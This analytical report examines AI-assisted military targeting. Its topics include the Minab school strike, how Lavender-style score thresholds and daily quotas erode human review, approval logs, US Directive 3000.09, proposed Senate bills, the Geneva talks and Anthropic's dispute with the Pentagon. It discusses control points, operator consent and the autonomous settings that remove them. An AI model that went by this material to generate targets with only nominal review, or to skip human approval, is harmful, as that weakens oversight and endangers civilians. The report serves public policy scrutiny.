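In Minab, the choice of data mattered most. A reviewer who checks a proposed target only against the database that produced it will find that they agree, even if the database is wrong. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so a check against public sources would have had a good chance of revealing it. Each database entry also needs the date when a person last confirmed it, and somebody needs the authority to correct it.

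The effect of a score threshold is easy to underestimate. Suppose 20,000 of a million residents belong to an armed group (these figures are invented) and officers are considering lowering the threshold.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members marked | 10,000 (50%) | 15,000 (75%) |
| Other residents marked | 980 (0.1%) | 4,900 (0.5%) |
| Names on the list | 10,980 | 19,900 |
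| Wrong share of the list | 8.9% | 24.6% |

The lower threshold adds 8,920 names, of which 3,920 (44%) are wrong. If the military had tested the program's accuracy at the higher threshold, the result would no longer apply. The officer reviewing the names might not notice any difference, because each name would appear on the same screen in the same format.

A limit on civilian harm can also take a judgement away from the reviewer. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths early in the war for each junior militant Lavender had marked. Under a rule like this, the reviewer only has to check that the estimated number of civilian deaths is within the limit. Whoever set the limit has already weighed those lives against the military gain, without having seen the people or places involved. The IDF denies that it makes these assessments by category.

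The order of the queue determines which targets people examine before time runs out. A program might rank them by military value, how easy they are to hit, or how soon the opportunity will pass. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly moves a person up the queue when he arrives home, where he is easy to find but a strike would also endanger his family. The Minab site was on the first day's list, so it was among the targets that staff had to finalise under the greatest time pressure.

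A daily quota means that refusing a target creates more work, because the reviewer has to find a replacement. One of Abraham's sources said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that on days when they ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. A quota can therefore lower the threshold without anyone reconsidering how accurate the program is. It also limits the time for checking each target. A staff with 80 working hours a day can spend four hours on each of 20 targets, but only 12 minutes on each of 400.

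The reporting on Iran describes similar pressure but no fixed number. The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these programs to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

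### What a record of approval can prove

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the decision at Minab and AI had helped with targeting. Both statements may be true, but neither is evidence that anyone examined the target properly. The record can show the same name, time and word "approved" whether an officer studied the imagery for an hour or clicked after three seconds.

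To show whether someone exercised judgement, a log would need to record for each proposal:

- the evidence on the reviewer's screen, with the source and date of each item, and any related records that the program did not display
- the score, the threshold, the software version and the person who set the threshold
- the estimated civilian harm, the permitted limit and who approved that limit
- the number of proposals waiting, the time available and any quota for the day
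- which items the reviewer opened, for how long, and what they checked outside the program
- the decision and the reason for it, including refusals and any later reversal by a superior

Records of refusals are particularly useful for checking whether an officer catches a program's mistakes. Suppose the program is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that 50 proposals in a row are all correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an officer who approved 50 in a row almost certainly approved at least one mistake. A log that saved only approvals would not show this, because it would look the same whether the officer had refused five proposals or none.

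Even a detailed log can show that an officer opened a satellite image but not that they thought about it, and officers who know their viewing time is measured may leave images open. Test cases are a better measure of whether officers catch errors. The HALO Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the Pentagon to keep records of decisions and target selection for later review, according to MeriTalk. If it became law, its effect would depend heavily on whether those records included what the person reviewing the target saw.

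### Can software give the reviewer more evidence?

A manual process can also miss evidence, because analysts may lack the time to read every report or watch every video, and offices may keep their records in separate systems. Scott Bade, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) that the US military used to hold data it lacked the capacity to analyse. A program that finds a forgotten report and shows it to the reviewer would improve the decision.

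Minab partly supports this argument. The 2019 note existed, and software that searched both systems might have found it in seconds. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). No one can judge how well the new functions work without knowing how many errors they missed.

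A designer can separate the task of nominating targets from the task of searching for reasons to reject them. The checking program should use different sources from the nominating program where possible, and list the sources it searched so that staff do not mistake an incomplete search for a clean result. It also needs to be accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions. The software has probably changed since then. Better object recognition would not necessarily have saved the school either, because the error was in the database's information about the building.

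The argument also assumes that staff use the time they save to check the results. Central Command's spokesman described that arrangement, with AI screening the data and analysts verifying the results. But if commanders ask for more targets because preparation is faster, each target may get no more attention than before, or less.

### Procedures a unit could adopt

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes five procedures that a unit could try without waiting for new doctrine. In its hypothetical scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's program has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice.

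The operator would first read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data's source. The commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorising the strike. A "bias flag" would mark recommendations based on doubtful data, for example because an ally supplied the data or the model had recently been updated. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. The legal officer would ask five standard questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. After the strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence, the checks made and any warning about the training data.

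The legal officer's question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable, because it could reveal that a reviewer has only repeated the database's label. Reading out a confidence score is less useful, since a program can give a high score to a building it has wrongly recorded as a barracks. As on the Vincennes, a second approval adds little if both officers rely on the same report.

Time is a problem for all of these procedures. Asking and answering five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, which is enough to report a check already made but not to make one. The article suggests a shorter checklist for urgent strikes. A unit could also do more of the checking when the target first enters the list.

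For planned strikes on fixed sites, a stricter flag would be reasonable. If nobody had confirmed what a building was used for within, say, the past month, the program would hold the target until a person had looked at a recent image. This would have applied to Minab, where planners reportedly used imagery about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Waiting would be riskier with a mobile launcher about to fire, so commanders might want an exception for urgent targets. That exception would have to be narrow, because a demand for 1,000 strikes in a day can make every target seem urgent.

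## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has set US policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy. The latest publicly reported version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the reissue "a clarification, not a major change".

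The directive allows the Pentagon to develop and use a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if the weapon meets certain design and testing requirements. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, although people often describe it in those ways.

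### How the directive classifies weapons

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

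The semi-autonomous class is wider than its name suggests. Software in these weapons may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The Ukrainian crew near Borysivka made that decision when they locked on to a warehouse, so their drone would count as semi-autonomous if the US military used it. A drone whose operator approves the software's proposed target after a two-second glance would also count, because the definition doesn't specify how carefully the operator must choose.

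One selection can cover several targets if they form a specific target group, which means a discrete group such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Under this definition, an uncrewed jet sent to attack one flight of four enemy fighters is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, while one sent to attack any hostile aircraft in an area is acting as an autonomous weapon. The Air Force's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could cover either order.

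The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore probably excludes an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact, though adding terminal guidance would probably bring the drone within its scope.

It also leaves out anything that is not a weapon system, probably including stand-alone targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That change alone might not have brought Maven before the senior officials, because a weapon system counts as merely semi-autonomous if people make the final selection of targets.

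### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate".

The requirement concerns the use of force in general and does not mention a decision on each attack. Before development, reviewing officials check that people can exercise this judgement in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". A commander's decision to send a munition into an area for half an hour can therefore count as exercising this judgement, even if nobody approves the particular target it hits. Just Security likewise reads the standard as not requiring constant operator control.

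Human Rights Watch has criticised the standard as vague, with good reason. The directive does not specify how much a person must know, how recent the information must be or how many attacks one decision may cover. If a munition can search 25 square kilometres for 30 minutes, one official could find the level of human judgement appropriate and another could find it far too low, and the directive contains no test for deciding between them.

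According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations defended the open wording in a 2016 statement as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the environment, the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

The officials are right that context matters, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't make the same decisions as staff who have days to plan a strike on a building. But a standard can depend on context and still be specific in each case, as speed limits are for different roads. The Pentagon could keep its general principle and require each approval to state the largest permitted area, the longest time between a human decision and an attack, and the number of attacks one decision may cover.

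### Testing, training and displays

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass rigorous testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The Department of Defense also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour and to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon. Lawyers must check that the weapon complies with the law of war.

This work is meant to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive expressly rejects minimizing risk by never attacking, but it sets no numerical limit.

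The directive's definition of an unintended engagement became broader in 2023. The 2012 wording, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version covers any use of force against them. The missile that passed just behind the second F/A-18 over the Red Sea would count only under the newer definition. Including near misses is sensible because they reveal the same faults as hits and are usually more common.

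The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. They must also regularly review whether operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including under enemy interference. The Patriot training that preceded the 2003 shootdowns used generic threats and few false alarms, so it would probably not meet this requirement.

The directive requires a weapon's display to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and to give feedback on the system's status. The Gettysburg's crew lacked such feedback and didn't know that their IFF was down. The directive is less strict about the evidence behind a target. Data sources must be transparent to and auditable by "relevant personnel", who might be engineers after the attack rather than the operator before it.

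### After the radio link fails

The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, so designers have to combine several provisions. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain new input from the operator.

Losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. A drone may continue towards a target that its operator selected, as long as it stays within the intended limits. A drone that searches for a new target is acting as an autonomous weapon and needs the corresponding approval.

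By definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement even if the weapon system fails, and the Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. A weapon that the operator can stop only over a jammable radio link therefore doesn't seem to qualify. One solution is for the weapon to stop attacking whenever the link drops.

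### Which weapons need senior approval

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

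At the development stage, these officials examine the design, the planned tests and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the fielding stage, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's performance in realistic conditions. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way forces use the weapon.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups from this review, though not from the general requirements:

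- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by intercepting equipment such as missiles in urgent or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

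The table applies these rules to systems from earlier cases, as if US forces operated all of them. The "no" entries for semi-autonomous use are for cases where nobody intends to use an autonomous mode.

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has locked on to | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Uncrewed jet sent to attack one particular enemy flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
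| The same jet sent to attack any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Close-in gun firing automatically at missiles, with a crew able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| V2U searching for targets with no link | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for missile defence has a practical basis, since the weapons attack equipment and may have only seconds to act. But it probably covers the Patriot, whose computer classified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so three senior officials would not have to examine how such a weapon treats friendly aircraft, although testers still would. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader in that it doesn't require the attack to be urgent.

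The review can also happen late or be waived. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. A developer can therefore build and test an early prototype before the officials review it. The prototype counts as fielded once a unit puts it into operational use. When the military need is urgent, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if any of the officials involved requests it. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality.

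It is not publicly known whether the officials have approved any offensive autonomous weapon. Just Security found no reports that US forces had deployed one, but it also found no direct Pentagon statement that they had not.

### Harpy: one munition in two classes

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If a US unit launched one to patrol an area and attack any radar of a certain type, the weapon would be autonomous because the operator would have chosen a type of target rather than a specific target group. None of the exemptions would apply to such an offensive mission.

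If reconnaissance has located one enemy radar, and the unit times the launch and plans the route so that the drone will probably detect only that radar, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense includes "fire and forget" munitions in that category if they rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that they will detect only the intended target.

The word "maximize" sets no minimum. If other radars of the same type are scattered at random, with an average of one per 500 square kilometres, the chance that the drone's seeker covers at least one of them is:

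Chance = 1 − e^(−π × radius² ÷ 500)

| Radius that the seeker covers | Chance of at least one unselected radar |
|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.5% |
| 5 km | 14.5% |
| 10 km | 46.7% |

These densities are invented. A unit might do everything possible to keep other radars out of view and still face a risk of nearly one in two. The directive gives no figure at which the weapon stops being semi-autonomous, so a careful specification would include one.

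### Tanks that scatter after approval

Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that then scatters. The formation was a specific target group when the commander approved the attack.

The approval arguably still holds, because the commander selected particular tanks and those are the same tanks wherever they drive. This argument is convincing if a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank and passed its position to the swarm, because the swarm would then attack only objects that a person had selected.

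If nobody has followed the tanks, the software has little more to go on than the model of tank and the area to search. It has to determine which tanks belonged to the formation, and according to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgement. That is the better reading when tracks are lost, because the directive gives a model of tank as an example of what does not count as a specific target group. Suppose the commander selected ten tanks and five others of the same model are nearby. If a drone attacks one of the fifteen at random, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody selected it. It may still be an enemy tank and a lawful target, so the attack could be legal under the law of war and also count as autonomous under US policy.

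Even before the Pentagon clarifies the definition, designers can program the swarm to prompt the operator for a new decision, or to turn back, if it loses track of a tank or the formation spreads beyond a set distance. This would fit the duty to stop or seek new input when a weapon can't stay within the operator's intentions.

### When a software setting changes the class

The directive defines autonomous weapons by their capability and semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but waits for the operator's decision to attack, arguably meets both definitions.

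The Department of Defense's review rules resolve this overlap by intended use, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. If the department planned to use such a mode on some missions, the drone would need senior review even if most units always required an operator's consent.

Outsiders can rarely see that intention. A 2021 UN report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used in Libya to attack convoys and retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputes this. Just Security uses the case to show that technical capacity alone does not establish whether a weapon was fully autonomous. The lack of a data link does not establish this either, as with the V2U.

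The acquisition rules for US weapons are supposed to require officials to document why a system is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who direct US military operations, must then ensure that nobody without specific approval uses or modifies the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander who wanted to switch a drone from attacking only with human consent to attacking autonomously on an offensive mission would therefore need the senior review or a waiver, however quick the switch was to make.

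The change is easy to see in what engineers call a state transition matrix, which shows the states a system can move between. A simplified version for an attack drone looks like this:

| Current state | Next state on consent | Next state on the autonomous setting |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Tracking a possible target | Tracking a possible target |
| Tracking a possible target | Waiting for the operator | Attacking |
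| Waiting for the operator | Attacking if the operator approves, otherwise searching | Not used |

The autonomous setting removes the control point by letting the drone move directly from tracking to attacking. Under the directive, changes to this matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system. They should, because results from tests in the consent setting depend on operators catching some of the software's errors. In the earlier example of 200 proposals, 2.1% of the attacks that a careful operator approved were on wrong targets, compared with the 5% that would have been if the same software had attacked without the operator.

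The Department of Defense requires appropriate protection against tampering and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it doesn't specify how to lock a setting that makes a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. If the crew can change that setting from an ordinary menu, only an order prevents them from doing so. The safest option is to leave the autonomous mode out of the software that units receive. That would slow an urgent change, so commanders might prefer to keep the mode installed but locked. In that case, someone outside the unit should hold the key, the display should always show the current mode, and the system should record who changed it and when.

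### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year.

News coverage up to early December does not report a new version or any change to the definitions or approvals. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without announcing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The presidential memorandum also called for a classified annex.

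The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update might contain. The White House calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could treat the senior review as one of those barriers. It also calls for deliberate adoption and reliable, controllable AI systems, which could justify keeping the review. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that acts unless a person vetoes it could meet that definition, and perhaps so could one that people correct only after a bad result. The memorandum doesn't mention the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard, which bills in Congress would also change.

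The April doctrine points towards less human involvement. It describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. When NDTV's story appeared in June, a Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The 2023 directive doesn't require this, so the statement is a claim about practice. The official did not specify which decisions are critical.

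Just Security recommends a narrower update that would explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. It also recommends that the Pentagon clarify how the directive would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out multistep operations. Such agents could shape an attack without being part of any one weapon, like the targeting software that the directive probably excludes.

People would still have to apply any better definitions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps staff learn its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten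 authorised posts by February. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But the answers are worrying for any weapons projects among them, because the directive relies on monitoring to show when a weapon needs new tests.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also affect oversight. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027 and to seek "service-like authorities" from Congress. An existing office is preparing the command and developing a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Neither article describes transferring the approval powers in Directive 3000.09. If the command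 gained authority to buy weapons as well as use them, it would have an interest in getting them approved quickly. Under the 2023 version of the directive, it would still need approval from three officials outside the command for any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt.

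## Proposed limits in Congress, in Geneva and in supply contracts

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, as the White House ordered it to do in June 2026. That year, outsiders tried to set limits that the Pentagon could not change alone. Senators proposed laws, diplomats in Geneva discussed international rules, and the AI company Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions in its contract. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills, the Geneva talks were due to continue for two more years, and the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's products from its systems.

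### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the Senate's defence bill

The proposal that got furthest is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, approved by 18 votes to 9 in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. Its systems would also have to enable "commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Most of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but it also takes a lot from another Democratic senator, Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot.

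Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines the new phrase. A commander or operator must be able to understand the context in which the weapon works, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. To meet the bill's design requirements, an engineer would have to build:

- a display that shows the weapon's status and enough of its decision logic for the operator to oversee it
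- a command that stops the use of force during a mission
- a manual mode for when the autonomous functions are degraded, jammed or deceived by false signals
- a recorder for target data, decision logic and the operator's actions

These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirements for supervision, stopping and manual control in the first three apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could therefore argue that a munition with no radio doesn't need a stop command, because its design leaves no way to send one. Manual control raises a similar problem. A ship's crew can take over a jammed gun by hand, but jamming a drone cuts the link its operator needs for manual control, so the engineer would have to add a second link or claim the exception.

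The Senate text is less strict than press accounts make it sound. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of people from the kill chain. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If the Pentagon still decides which levels are appropriate, it also largely decides what the ban covers. The committee's ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon is much clearer because it specifies the decision.

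The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, would check compliance. Under Kelly's bill, it would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision, and a separate team would have to try to jam and deceive the weapon. To show with 95% confidence that a stop command fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 successful stops in a row. The bill requires retesting after every significant software update, so monthly updates could mean almost 3,600 tests a year for one function of one weapon. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

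Under Kelly's bill, Congress would receive reports and classified briefings twice a year. The bill would also create a repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include near misses and wrong target selections that people caught in time. Records of those corrected selections would help show whether the operators' control points work.

### The HALO Act and two stricter proposals

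Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act (the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*) is more specific. It makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and requires that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Under the bill, this commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon.

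The person accountable under the bill could be a general far from the fighting. A general who personally decided each of the first 1,000 strikes on Iran would have had 86 seconds for each, without sleep. The general would probably approve a class of attacks instead and leave subordinates or software to apply the limits. The bill would then make a named person accountable, but not necessarily the person who knows most about the target.

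A weapon would have to complete its attacks "within a designated timeframe and designated geographic area" and against a designated set of targets. It could not widen these limits without a person's explicit authorisation, and would have to stop if it could not stay within them. An engineer could put the limits in a run-time monitor outside the targeting software. To detect when the weapon has exceeded its time or left its area, the monitor would need a clock and a position that remain reliable when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

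The HALO Act would also bar uncrewed weapons that lose communications from selecting and engaging targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The 2023 directive has no such rule. If an operator had selected a truck before a drone lost communications, the drone could still attack that truck but not a different one.

The rule covers individual targets, specific groups, and general classes or types that an operator has not selected, so it could be read as allowing an operator to select "howitzers" before launch and let the drone search for them on its own. Schiff probably meant to forbid this, since the longer list seems intended to widen the ban, but the bill should forbid it explicitly.

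Another clause requires the weapon to show operators the quality and sufficiency of its data in near real time, which might have helped the Gettysburg's crew. But the bill's definition of an unintended engagement, like the one in the 2012 version of the directive, leaves out near misses.

Two other bills would apparently restrict autonomous attacks more tightly. MeriTalk reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes "without human authorization". If this means authorisation for each strike, the bill requires consent and could rule out using a close-in gun's automatic mode against aircraft with people aboard, unless switching on the mode counts as authorisation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict fully autonomous weapons and require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions"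 involving AI.

| Proposal | Must a person approve each attack? | What an engineer would mainly have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Only where the Pentagon considers it appropriate | A stop command, manual control and a detailed log |
| HALO Act | No, if a commander has approved a class of attacks | Limits that the software can't widen, and a block on new targets after link loss |
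| AI Guardrails Act | Apparently yes, for lethal strikes | A weapon lock that opens only on an operator's approval |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Senior officials must approve certain actions | A hold on those actions until the approval arrives |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The defence bill stalled in the full Senate. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Kelly had voted against the bill in committee because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise.

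Both versions contain some form of incident reporting. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a House programme to track and fix AI problems across the Pentagon. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House also wants updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. A compromise could plausibly keep the reporting and drop the requirement that humans be ultimately responsible.

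The four bills by Kelly, Schiff, Slotkin and Gillibrand do not appear to have advanced on their own. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the text behind the committee's provisions, is in line to chair the committee. The wording therefore has a good chance of returning next year even if this bill fails.

### The Geneva text and the Red Cross's proposal

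The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the review conference in November 2026, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

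The group's 2023 report called on states, when necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A draft from May 2025 also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" arguably requires more than the US phrase does, since a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no way to affect the weapon. But "context-appropriate" leaves states about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate levels" does.

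An engineer could turn those limits into settings for target type, time, area and number of attacks. The settings would need figures, which the 2023 wording doesn't include.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on all others. The restrictions include the limits on targets, time, area and scale described earlier in its position paper, and a requirement to keep the weapons away from civilians.

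A designer could comply with the ban on targeting people by leaving people out of the recognition software's list of targets and blocking any attack on a person. These measures would not protect the driver of a truck that the software is allowed to attack, nor would they cover a program such as Lavender, which scores people but leaves the attack to officers. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply because states would need to agree on a test and an acceptable error rate.

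### Two more years of talks

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, although its forces depend heavily on drones that finish attacks without a link to an operator.

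On 21 November, after hours of negotiation over a few words, the parties agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether to make it binding. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited by the Greek technology site InfoCom. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

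States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, without Russia's consent. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But such a treaty would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they joined, and those three countries operate many of the systems discussed so far.

Either arrangement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles from outside, but two drones that look identical may carry different software, and a user could change the permitted area just before launch. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what a Russian drone was trained to attack only because they recovered its computer after the drone killed three people. A treaty could require states to keep mission settings and logs and show them to investigators after a suspected violation. States would probably resist, because the records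 could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a supplier's limits on how its product could be used. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. That September, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

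In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the terms, but it refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Contractors must also certify that they don't use Claude in their military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Other federal agencies can still use Claude.

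The restriction on autonomous warfare was narrower than the public argument suggested. Claude was one of the language models in Maven during the Iran war, but people still approved the strikes, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons presumably did not cover that use. The restriction would not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab.

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside the first designation because that law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design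 or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive.

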